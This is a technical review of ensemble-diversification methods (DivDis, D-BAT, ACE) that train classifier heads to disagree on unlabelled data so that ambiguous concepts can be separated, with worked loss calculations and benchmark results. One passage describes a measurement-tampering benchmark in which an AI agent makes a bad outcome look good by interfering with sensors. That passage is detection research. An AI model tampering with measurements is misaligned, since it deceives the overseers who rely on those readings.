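Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT at about the same time. D-BAT trains its networks in turn. The first learns from the source labels in the ordinary way. The second learns from the same labels but also minimises its agreement with the first on the target data. For a target example x, the agreement loss is

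A(x) = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to answer 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If the models choose their answers independently with these probabilities, the expression in brackets is the probability that they disagree. The second model minimises its source loss plus α times the average of A(x), where α sets the strength of the disagreement.

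A worst-case argument motivates this loss. Suppose the intended concept fits the source labels and is correct on the target data. Then the first model's error on the target data can't exceed its largest disagreement there with any function that fits the source labels. Training the second model is a search for the function that disagrees most.

Pagliardini and colleagues tried training both models at once, but found this unstable. It also tended to produce two fairly complex classifiers and miss the simplest one, which could be the one the user wants. The best value of α ranged from 1 to 0.000001 across their experiments. Large networks needed smaller values because they could more easily disagree without learning a new feature.

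"Agree to Disagree" also proves that, in a simplified setting with two completely correlated features, D-BAT's second model learns whichever feature the first model ignores. The proof assumes that the first model has learned only one feature and that the target data contain only the unfamiliar combinations, such as cows on sand and camels on grass.

The second assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first model has learned a blend of cow and grass and gives a probability of 0.5 on every cow on sand. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × p₂(1) + 0.5 × p₂(0) = 0.5, whatever the second model predicts. The loss therefore does not push the second model toward either answer on the photographs that could separate the concepts. Daniels and colleagues similarly attribute D-BAT's poor results on some datasets to the lack of a strong bias toward one concept.

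### ACE: confident disagreement on selected examples

The target data usually include familiar combinations, such as cows on grass, on which the candidates should agree. ACE therefore trains the heads to disagree on only some of the target examples. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of target data on which the concepts disagree.

With two heads, there are two patterns of disagreement: (1, 0), where the first head answers 1 and the second answers 0, and (0, 1). For each pattern g and each target example x, the program multiplies the heads' probabilities for the answers in that pattern:

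P_g(x) = p₁(g₁ | x) × p₂(g₂ | x).

It then selects the k_g examples with the highest values, where k_g is the number of examples in the batch times the lower bound for that pattern, rounded down. The target loss is

Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) Σ_x [ −log p₁(g₁ | x) − log p₂(g₂ | x) ],

where the inner sum runs over the selected examples and λ_g is a weight. Minimising it makes the heads more confident in their disagreement on the examples where they already disagree most.

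For example, suppose both heads start by using a blend of cow and grass, with slight differences from their random starting weights. For one cow on sand, the first head gives "1" a probability of 0.55 and the second gives it 0.45, so the value for the pattern (1, 0) is 0.55 × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.30. For a cow on grass, both heads give "1" a probability of 0.99, so the value is 0.99 × (1 − 0.99), or about 0.01. The program selects the cow on sand and trains the first head toward 1 and the second toward 0. If the network represents other cows on sand in a similar way, the heads will start to disagree on those too.

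In the main experiments, each batch contained 64 target examples. A mix-rate bound of 0.5, split equally between the two patterns, selects 16 examples for each, and a bound of 0.1 selects three for each. Daniels and colleagues usually raise the bound gradually from zero so that the heads can learn the source labels before they have to disagree on many examples.

This equal split is the default. An aggregated version handles cases where one pattern is much more common than the other. It ranks examples from both patterns together and selects those with the highest values, so all the selected examples may come from one pattern.

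Training toward definite answers also pushes the boundary between the two labels away from the selected examples. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help the heads learn human concepts instead of blends, because they assume that few examples lie near the boundary of a human concept.

### Comparing the losses on the cow photographs

The published formulas can be used to calculate which pairs of concepts each loss favours, but none of the three papers includes this calculation. Suppose there are 100 target photographs, 25 each of cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. The candidates are again "cow", "grass", "cow and grass", and "cow or grass".

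"Cow" and "grass" are independent in these photographs, so their mutual information is zero. "Cow and grass" is true of 25 photographs and "cow or grass" of 75. Both answer 1 on the 25 cows on grass, both answer 0 on the 25 camels on sand, and they disagree on the other 50. Using logarithms to base 2, their mutual information is

¼ log [¼ / (¼ × ¾)] + ¼ log [¼ / (¾ × ¼)] + ½ log [½ / (¾ × ¾)] ≈ 0.12 bits.

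The table gives this figure for several pairs of heads. The next column adds the frequency penalties for both heads, with each label expected half the time and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The last column gives D-BAT's loss, calculated with natural logarithms. It assumes that each head gives its answer a probability of 0.99, because the loss would be infinite if two completely certain heads agreed. The "undecided" heads give each label a probability of 0.5 for cows on sand and camels on grass.

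| Two heads | Photographs on which they disagree | Mutual information | With frequency penalties | D-BAT's agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cow"; "grass" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.97 |
| "Cow and grass"; "cow or grass" | 50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| "Cow"; "cow and grass" | 25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 2.95 |
| Both undecided | – | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.31 |
| "Cow"; "cow" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.92 |

Mutual information is only 0.12 bits lower for the pair "cow" and "grass" than for the pair "cow and grass" and "cow or grass". The frequency penalty widens the gap to 0.50 bits, because "cow and grass" outputs 1 too rarely and "cow or grass" outputs it too often. The penalty has this effect because the two labels are equally common for both "cow" and "grass" in this example.

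D-BAT's loss is the same for the first two pairs, since it depends only on how often confident heads disagree. Because the models are trained in turn, what the first one learns determines which pair results. If it has learned "cow", the function that disagrees with it most is "grass". If it has learned "cow and grass", that function is "cow or grass", and the list contains neither of the concepts a person would name.

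ACE's loss also depends on the direction of each disagreement. The next table shows whether completely confident heads can reach a target loss of zero when the user sets the mix-rate bound to 0.5. At that bound, the equal split requires 25 photographs for each pattern, and the aggregated version requires 50 in total.

| Two heads | Pattern (1, 0) | Pattern (0, 1) | Zero loss with equal split | Zero loss with aggregation |
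|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cow"; "grass" | 25 | 25 | yes | yes |
| "Cow and grass"; "cow or grass" | 0 | 50 | no | yes |
| "Cow"; "cow and grass" | 25 | 0 | no | no |

The equal split excludes every pair except "cow" and "grass". In all the other pairs, one function implies the other, so they can disagree in only one direction. For example, every photograph that satisfies "cow and grass" also satisfies "cow". Lower bounds exclude the same pairs, as long as the program selects at least one photograph for each pattern. The aggregated version can't distinguish the pair "cow" and "grass" from the pair made up of the two combinations. With a bound of 0.25 or less, it also accepts "cow" with "cow and grass".

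But the equal split can fail when the target data are unbalanced. In the usual Waterbirds target data, about 40% of the photographs show landbirds on water and 10% show waterbirds on land. A bound of 0.5 would require 25% for each pattern, so even perfect bird and background classifiers couldn't reach zero loss. Daniels and colleagues found that the equal split did better on balanced datasets and aggregation did better on unbalanced ones. Someone who knew that each pattern made up at least 10% of the data could use an equal split with a total bound of 0.2, which would still exclude the two combinations.

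If two DivDis heads have already learned "cow" and "grass", a third that learns "cow and grass" adds 0.31 bits of mutual information with each of them, or 0.62 in total. A second copy of "cow" would add 1 bit. Minimising mutual information therefore favours a combination over a duplicate, and with four heads it favours having all four functions. In D-BAT, the first two models would confidently disagree on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. A third model would have the lowest average agreement with them if it gave a probability of 0.5 on those photographs, so it would tend to do that instead of learning another concept.

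These comparisons cover only four functions. Other functions can reach the same minimum loss by dividing the cows on sand and the camels on grass in ways that nobody would recognise as a concept. Finding out which functions real networks learn requires experiments.

### The first experiments

Besides their test with twenty linear heads, Lee and colleagues trained a network with two heads on the same points in a plane. The heads first learned similar boundaries, but after about 100 training steps, one classified points by their horizontal coordinate and the other by their vertical coordinate. The heads still diverged this way when the researchers added noise that made one coordinate less predictive of the labels.

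The main test on photographs used Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues removed the training photographs of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so bird and background correlated completely in the remaining 4,555. The target data included all four combinations. Each method in the table used two heads or models except Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
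|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8 |
| Plain ensemble, with the better model chosen using target labels | 36.0 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 |
| DivDis without the frequency penalty | 77.5 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

DivDis used 16 labelled target examples to choose between its heads. Choosing between the members of a plain ensemble in the same way barely helped, so DivDis's advantage came mainly from training the heads to differ. The frequency penalty raised worst-group accuracy by about five points on Waterbirds and four on a text dataset, but slightly lowered it on two tasks with celebrity photos. Results without the penalty varied enough between runs that its benefit is uncertain.

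DivDis didn't always help. In one celebrity task, the intended concept was wavy hair, which always occurred with high cheekbones in the source data. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO.

The chest X-rays with drains are a more natural case, since nobody built the correlation into the data. DivDis raised the AUC for collapsed lungs without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737 and barely changed it for those with one. The gain is small, and the experimenters needed to know about the drains to build target data in which half of the images had one.

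In the MNIST-CIFAR training images, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck. DivDis identified the vehicle in over 75% of target images, while the other methods did no better than chance (50%). Pagliardini and colleagues reported 73.3% for D-BAT on a dataset built in the same way. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the target images pair the digit and vehicle as in training. A head that classified all of those correctly and guessed on the rest would also score 75%, without having learned to recognise vehicles. D-BAT did much better when the second concept was easier to learn. With coats and dresses in place of cars and trucks, it reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for ordinary training.

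D-BAT can also use target data that differ from the data the classifier will finally work on. In one test, the experimenters replaced the cars and trucks in the target images with other objects, such as frogs and cats, and accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. With clothing, the same kind of change reduced accuracy only from 94.8% to 89.0%. In these tests, the experimenters chose the better of the two models using labelled images in which the digit no longer predicted the label.

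Lee and colleagues also tested whether DivDis can find more than two concepts. Each image combined smaller images of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a car. All four predicted the label in the source data. For each concept, the table shows the highest accuracy that any head reached on images in which the four varied independently. The last row shows an approximate upper limit for each concept.

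| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, two heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, four heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Upper limit | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

With four heads, DivDis recovered the digit almost perfectly, the house number and clothing partly, and the object hardly at all, so it did not give a complete list of the four concepts. An earlier method, proposed by Teney and colleagues in 2021, trains models to respond to different parts of the input. With 16 models, it scored 58.4% on the object, better than DivDis, and its overall results improved further with up to 96 models.

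### ACE on the original Waterbirds data

Accuracy on the bird label shows only whether an ensemble found the intended concept, so Daniels and colleagues also measured how well the ensemble's heads identified the background, which is the alternative concept. They used the original Waterbirds data, in which about 5% of the training photographs show a bird against the unusual background. Both heads trained on the bird labels, so a head that followed the background perfectly would mislabel the birds in those photographs.

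The table gives percentages. The numbers after ACE are the lower bounds on the mix rate; the true mix rate was about 0.5. The last column is worst-group accuracy on the bird label, with its variation between runs.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
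| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the only method that clearly found both concepts. Its advantage over DivDis on the bird label is small compared with the variation between runs, but its background accuracy is almost 18 points higher. Judged by bird accuracy alone, the two methods' lists would look equally good. Here too, a head could score about 75% on the background by getting the familiar combinations right and guessing on the others, and neither DivDis nor ACE with the lower bound scored higher than that.

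The D-BAT result may partly reflect the settings. On the same dataset, Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% average accuracy on the bird label with α set to 0.0001, while Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, a value from their experiments with complete correlation. DivDis also did worse than in the original experiments, where its worst-group accuracy was between 81.0% and 85.6%. Lee and colleagues got those figures by tuning it with labelled target data, whereas Daniels and colleagues tuned it without target labels. How the loss affects the heads therefore depends heavily on how much information the user has for choosing its weights.

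In another test, Daniels and colleagues revealed the second concept by training one head on bird labels and the other on background labels. D-BAT's bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because the first model now represented a single concept for the second to disagree with. This agrees with the calculation, in which D-BAT's second concept depends entirely on its first.

ACE can also handle concepts that disagree in only one direction, if the user knows the direction in advance. Daniels and colleagues tested this on measurement tampering, a task in which an AI agent can make a bad outcome look good by interfering with the sensors. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so "the outcome is good" implies "the sensors report a good outcome", just as "cow and grass" implies "cow". They therefore kept only one pattern of disagreement in the loss, where the sensors report a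 good outcome but the outcome is bad. ACE did better than DivDis and two simple baselines on both datasets, and came within 1% of the best method on one of them. The best method was a classifier trained to recognise cases where the sensors contradict each other, which ACE did not use.

### HappyFaces and CoinRun

The company Aligned AI turned Armstrong's example of faces with "happy" or "sad" printed on them into a benchmark called HappyFaces. The word and the expression always match in the labelled images, while the unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier based on the word and another based on the expression, without labels for any image where the two differ.

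The benchmark varies the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled images whose word and expression don't match. It measures the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%. These low rates are realistic because a system that has just encountered a new situation may have seen few examples of it. Aligned AI reported that its method reached 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over the full range. If both classifiers relied on the word, they would average 75% on the balanced validation images, because they would get every word right but only half of the expressions.

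*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to an agent that plays a video game. The agent moves through a level and receives a reward when it collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fitted the rewards. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place.

The experimenters first let the agent explore 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. ACE used images from this exploration and the original reward data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for collecting the coin. A person could then compare a high-scoring image for each function and choose the correct function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

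| Agent | New levels in which it collected the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.5 |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4 |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin reward | 71.7 |

The random agent shows how often an agent gets the coin just because it lies on the way. Ordinary training improved on the random agent by less than four percentage points, and ACE with the person's choice improved on it by about sixteen. The agents' behaviour also supports the result. In one level, the ordinarily trained agent and the ACE agent both passed the coin, but only the ACE agent went back for it. The other kept jumping against the wall at the end of the level.

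However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward functions, because the ACE agent received extra training in levels like those in the test and the ordinary agent didn't. No control agent received that training with the original goal. Armstrong and colleagues also describe ACE as a proprietary algorithm and don't give its loss, so readers can't reproduce the experiment from the paper or tell whether it used the loss that Daniels and colleagues published two years later.

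## How an ensemble's list goes wrong

An ensemble's heads learn different concepts only if the target data include examples on which those concepts predict different labels. Even then, the heads may disagree too much, too little, or about something that no person would recognise as a meaning of the label.

### No disagreement to find

If every target photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, classifying by "cow" and classifying by "grass" produce identical predictions, so no loss computed from the heads' predictions can separate them. Benoit and colleagues tested this on CelebA photographs, with hair colour as the intended concept. Gender correlated completely with hair colour in the source data, and they varied how often that pairing was broken in the target data. They trained the heads of DivDis one after another, as D-BAT does, so that the two methods differed mainly in their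 losses. The table gives average accuracy on hair colour, in per cent.

| Method | Mix rate 0 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 74.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| DivDis, heads trained in turn | 73.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 |

Both methods did worst at a mix rate of zero. On the images that join a digit to a car or truck, their accuracy fell to about chance.

The target loss rewards disagreement between heads even when the concepts all give the same labels on the target photographs. If those photographs resemble the source photographs, heads that disagree on the target set will probably make mistakes on the source set too. A drop in source accuracy as soon as the heads start to disagree is therefore a warning sign.

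In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative that needs no target data. Their method finds hard training examples and encourages the models to disagree on them. They report large benefits on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. But under complete correlation, a hard example is still a cow on grass, perhaps blurred or half hidden, and both concepts give it the same label. Disagreement on such examples therefore can't show which head follows the animal.

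### A wrong assumption about the mix rate

The three methods are designed for different amounts of disagreement between the concepts. Daniels and colleagues compared them on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They measured accuracy on both concepts and subtracted the accuracy of ordinary training. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that.

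Daniels and colleagues explain this pattern with the idea of proper scoring. A loss is proper if the correct answers achieve its lowest possible value. If it isn't, training can move the heads away from the correct concepts even after they have found them. For two concepts, the target losses are proper under these conditions:

| Method | Condition on the target data |
|---|---|
| DivDis | The mix rate equals p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0) |
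| D-BAT | The mix rate equals 1 |
| ACE | No pattern's lower bound exceeds its true share |

Here p₁(0) is the share of target examples for which the first concept's answer is 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The DivDis formula gives the rate at which two statistically independent concepts disagree. This rate is 0.5 if either concept is true of half the examples, but not in general. For example, hair colour and gender were independent in the CelebA target data that Daniels and colleagues built with a mix rate of 0.75.

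Suppose 100 target photographs include 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, five cows on sand and five camels on grass. The mix rate is 0.1, and "cow" and "grass" share 0.53 bits of mutual information. If the first head follows "cow", the second must disagree with it on 50 photographs instead of ten to bring the mutual information between them to zero. It could follow "grass" but give the wrong answer for 20 of the cows on grass and 20 of the camels on sand. D-BAT's loss would keep falling until the heads disagreed on all 100. The source loss discourages these wrong answers because cows on grass and camels on sand resemble the source data, so it conflicts with the disagreement loss.

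ACE's condition is easier to satisfy, since any sufficiently low bound will do. But with a low bound of 0.1, ACE got worse as the mix rate rose. At a mix rate of 0.5, about 32 of the 64 target examples in a batch are disagreement examples, and this version trains on only six. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training also counts as proper, because the correct concepts fit the source labels perfectly. A proper loss can still have many other equally good solutions.

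The comparison might have favoured DivDis at 0.5, because the experimenters tuned the weight of each method's target loss on the datasets' default mix rates, which were mostly close to 0.5. But Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern for DivDis and D-BAT when they tuned the weight separately at each mix rate. Moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on images that join a digit to another picture. The differences between 0.5 and 1 are much smaller in the CelebA table.

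Benoit and colleagues also derived the pattern for straight-line classifiers on points in a plane. The source labels fit both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. The first model has learned the vertical coordinate, but the intended concept is the horizontal one. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second model learns the intended concept, while DivDis's second head learns a diagonal boundary that blends the two coordinates. At a mix rate of 0.5, DivDis learns the intended concept, while D-BAT's second model becomes the exact opposite of the first and mislabels the source data. The proof assumes classifiers that output only probabilities of 0 or 1, so a single agreement between the two models makes D-BAT's loss infinite. Trained classifiers behaved similarly.

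A loss can also fail even when the user wants as much disagreement as possible, because training needs a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that substitutes from earlier work are inconsistent, so minimising them perfectly may not maximise disagreement. The paper describes D-BAT's objective as based on the same quantity.

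### Estimating the mix rate

ACE requires a lower bound on the mix rate, and a user with unlabelled target data may not know what to choose. Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE with many different bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. ACE averages its target loss over the examples it selects, so the loss should stay roughly constant until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and ACE has to select examples on which the concepts agree.

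In the collection with five cows on sand and five camels on grass, a bound of 0.1 selects exactly those ten photographs. If the heads follow "cow" and "grass" and give their answers a probability of 0.99, the average loss per selected photograph is 0.02. A bound of 0.2 adds ten photographs of familiar combinations. On each of them, the loss counts one head's confident answer as wrong, so the average rises to 2.3.

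Real heads adapt to the bound during training, so the increase can be less obvious. Daniels and colleagues found a very strong signal on two artificial image datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. They choose the highest bound whose validation loss is within the lowest 20th percentile. They call this cut-off ad hoc because they chose it knowing the true mix rates and test results. Elsewhere, they describe it as 20% of the range of the validation loss, which is a different rule. The procedure needs many training runs, and nobody has yet shown that the cut-off works on other datasets.

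The same validation loss can guide other choices, such as when to stop training. It tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it was a good guide only when the mix rate suited the method.

Lee and colleagues suggested tuning DivDis using only labelled source data. In their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, source accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target data. But the source data in the original datasets include a few unusual combinations, such as waterbirds on land. When background and label are completely correlated, a head that follows the background can have perfect source accuracy. Daniels and colleagues found that the source loss was almost unrelated to DivDis's test error in this setting.

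### Disagreement through unrelated features

Even with the right mix rate, heads can disagree because of an irrelevant feature. Suppose all the source photographs come from one camera, and the target data contain equal numbers of the four kinds of photograph, with half of each kind taken by a second camera. One head follows "cow", and the other does the same for the first camera but gives the opposite answer for the second. Both fit every source label, and they disagree on half of the target data, equally often in each direction, so this pair satisfies all three losses as well as "cow" and "grass" do.

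Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads "may learn to disagree on the basis of unrelated features" while still performing well on the source data. They suggest penalizing differences between the network's representations of the source and target data. This could stop the network from using the camera, but it might also hide the cows on sand, which are another difference between the datasets.

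More heads would not guarantee a natural concept either. Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of 2N − 1 heads can disagree pairwise on at least half of N target examples without any head doing better than chance on the intended concept. Their construction, which comes from coding theory, works for example when N is a power of two. For two cows on sand and two camels on grass, it gives these seven heads:

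| Answers for the two cows, then the two camels | Concept | Answers that match "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Grass | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Cow and grass | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Cow or grass | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | None | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | None | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | None | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | None | 2 |

Every pair of heads differs on at least two photographs, and all seven can fit the source labels, but "cow" is missing from the set. The proof shows that such a set exists, but whether training finds it depends on the network's biases.

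ACE prefers boundaries in sparsely populated regions, where Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie. This preference could rule out heads that divide similar photographs arbitrarily. It wouldn't necessarily rule out a head that sorts photographs by camera, because photographs from two cameras may form separate clusters with an empty region between them.

Results from Benoit and colleagues are relevant to this expectation, although they tested DivDis and D-BAT, not ACE. They used an agreement score to measure how natural a set of labels is for a network. The score is how often two networks trained on those labels from different random starting weights agree on new examples. The table shows results on Waterbirds. The random labels were correct on the source data and random elsewhere.

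| Labels | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bird labels | 0.84 | 100 |
| Random labels | 0.55 | 50 |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3 |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9 |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1 |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3 |

Without pretraining, the heads learned something that networks reproduce reliably, but it was not the bird. It could have been mostly the background, which is also a human concept, but the low accuracy isn't enough to tell. The result shows that a concept can be natural for a network without being the one a person wants. It is only indirect evidence about ACE's assumption, because the agreement score doesn't measure how many examples lie near a boundary. Pretraining greatly improved accuracy while the agreement scores stayed high, which suggests that the assumption is safer for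 pretrained networks.

Some of the evidence for ACE comes from data that satisfy the assumption by design. Daniels and colleagues' version of the task with points in a plane replaces evenly spread points with four tight clusters, one in each quadrant. The gaps between clusters are the sparse regions that ACE looks for. Waterbirds is a better test because nobody arranged its photographs this way, and ACE identified both bird and background there with over 90% accuracy.

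A user can check for an unnatural candidate by looking for differences between the source and target data that are unrelated to the labels, such as cameras or dates, and testing whether any of them predicts where the heads disagree. Retraining with another random seed isn't enough to detect such a candidate, since the high agreement scores suggest that the same pattern might return.

### Too few heads

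Two heads can represent at most two concepts. Daniels and colleagues used two heads in every experiment. Lee and colleagues used two by default and say that using the right number is crucial. In their test with four concepts in each image, four heads recovered more of them than two heads did.

Benoit and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from additional heads. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Adding models to D-BAT left its best model at 57.1%, and the added models reached only about 45%. Much larger DivDis ensembles, with up to 64 heads, did worse. Preliminary checks suggested that the cause was averaging the loss over all pairs of heads, which number 2,016 in a 64-head ensemble.

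These experiments measured only accuracy on the intended concept, so a third head that learned another genuine alternative would have improved coverage without improving the score. The test with four concepts is therefore better evidence about coverage, though it used only one dataset.

ACE has a particular difficulty with larger ensembles. It works with disagreement groups, the patterns of answers in which at least two heads differ. F heads can give 2^F patterns of yes-or-no answers, and all the heads agree in two of them, which leaves 2^F − 2 disagreement groups. The default version of ACE divides the mix-rate bound equally among these groups. The table shows what happens with a bound of 0.5.

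| Heads | Disagreement groups | Examples selected per group in a batch of 64 | Batch size needed to select one per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 0 | 2,044 |

With ten heads and the usual batch size, the target loss selects nothing. A larger batch helps only if every pattern occurs in the target data. But some patterns never occur if one concept implies another, as "cow and grass" implies "cow".

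The aggregated version avoids this by ranking the patterns together, but it doesn't require all the heads to differ. If one head follows "cow" and the other nine follow "grass", the first disagrees confidently with the rest on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. The loss can reach zero even though the ten heads represent only two concepts. A user should compare the heads' predictions on the target data and count the distinct ones.

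DivDis scales more easily because it compares heads in pairs, and ten heads form only 45 pairs.

### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of loss. Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis and D-BAT with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows five of these combinations on Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object. The Waterbirds score is worst-group accuracy. For Office-Home, the networks trained on product images and clip art, and the score is average accuracy on real-world photographs. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer for images. Supervised pretraining uses ImageNet's images and labels, while MAE and DINO use only the images.

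| Network and pretraining | D-BAT, Waterbirds | DivDis, Waterbirds | D-BAT, Office-Home | DivDis, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 15.0 | 25.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet50, supervised | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, supervised | 57.2 | 22.7 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 47.6 | 11.2 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

The supervised ViT was the best network for both D-BAT and DivDis on Office-Home but one of the worst for DivDis on Waterbirds. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict the best network either, since the MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best in these tests. On Office-Home, the supervised ViT reached 75.9% with ordinary training, and D-BAT added only 3.3 points.

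The best network also depends on the target data. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The intended concept divided the categories into two groups of five. They then found two other labellings of the photographs, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that suits the convolutional network ResNet18. All three labellings agreed on the source data.

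The experiment used two sets of target data. In each, one network's preferred labelling always disagreed with the intended concept, and the other network's disagreed with it half the time.

| Labelling that always disagreed with the intended concept | Fully connected network (%) | ResNet18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet18's | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT works best when the intended concept is the opposite of what its first model learned, so changing only the target data reversed which network did better. This case was deliberately constructed, and the effect would probably be weaker on ordinary data. But a user still can't choose a network on one dataset and expect it to work on the next.

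Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each head a different architecture and pretraining. Without labelled target data, a user can at least train the ensemble on several networks and see which candidates recur. A candidate that appears with only one network may still be the intended one, so the check is more useful for adding candidates to the list than for removing them.

### Other kinds of shift

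DivDis reached only 55.0% worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA task, where a classifier has to recognise blond hair and the source data contain a few blond men. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, JTT, which gives extra weight to training examples that an ordinary classifier gets wrong, reached 81.1% when the experimenters tuned it for worst-group accuracy. When they tuned both methods for average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis had done much better on some CelebA tasks with complete correlation, but those used other pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick.

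Lee and colleagues do not explain the low figure. One possible reason is that blond men are rare. At a mix rate of 0.5, blond men made up about 1% of the images in the CelebA target data that Daniels and colleagues used. The published frequencies imply that a head that labels every blond man "not blond" has only about 0.04 bits more mutual information with a gender head than a correct hair-colour head has, so the disagreement loss penalizes that error only slightly. JTT, by contrast, can use the blond men in the source data directly.

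Some differences between source and target data involve no second concept that anyone has identified. The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. This is a good classification result, but it doesn't show whether the heads represented different concepts.

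A more difficult problem arises when the target examples are harder overall than the source examples. In the measurement-tampering test, the source data are easy cases with accurate sensors, and the target data are harder cases in which the agent may have tampered with the measurements. Daniels and colleagues warn that the heads may disagree even on cases where the outcome and the sensors agree, because all the target cases are harder. For example, a head that answers "bad" whenever a case looks difficult would fit the source labels and could produce the disagreement that lowers ACE's loss.

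ACE still outperformed DivDis on this test, but its assumption about the mix rate was close to correct, because the experimenters had set its bound to 0.1 and about 10% of the target cases were false positives. They did not measure how often the heads disagreed on cases without tampering, which would show whether difficulty had caused some of the disagreement.

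## Asking a person to choose among the candidates

A person can choose among candidates by answering two kinds of question. The first kind is about an example on which the candidates disagree, such as "What is the label of this photograph?" The answer counts against every candidate that predicted the other label. The second kind is about a description of one candidate, such as "Is grass the concept you meant?" By answering, the person accepts or rejects that candidate as a whole.

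A person who rejects the concept "grass" settles how to classify every cow on sand and every camel on grass, even if the target data contain neither. Labelling requires examples on which the classifiers disagree and which the person can label correctly, but it doesn't require an accurate description of each concept.

### Choosing which examples to label

DivDis ranks the target examples by how much the heads' predictions differ. If f_i(x) is the probability that head i gives to label 1, the score of an example x is

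Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|,

where the sum runs over every pair of heads. Suppose the cow head gives a cow on sand a probability of 0.95 and the grass head gives it 0.10. The score is 0.85. For a cow on grass, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, it is 0.01. Lee and colleagues obtain labels for the highest-scoring examples, usually 16 of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

With more than two heads, examples that divide the heads more evenly tend to rank higher. If ten confident heads split five to five, 25 pairs disagree, but if they split nine to one, only nine pairs do. An even split is useful because one label then counts against half of the heads.

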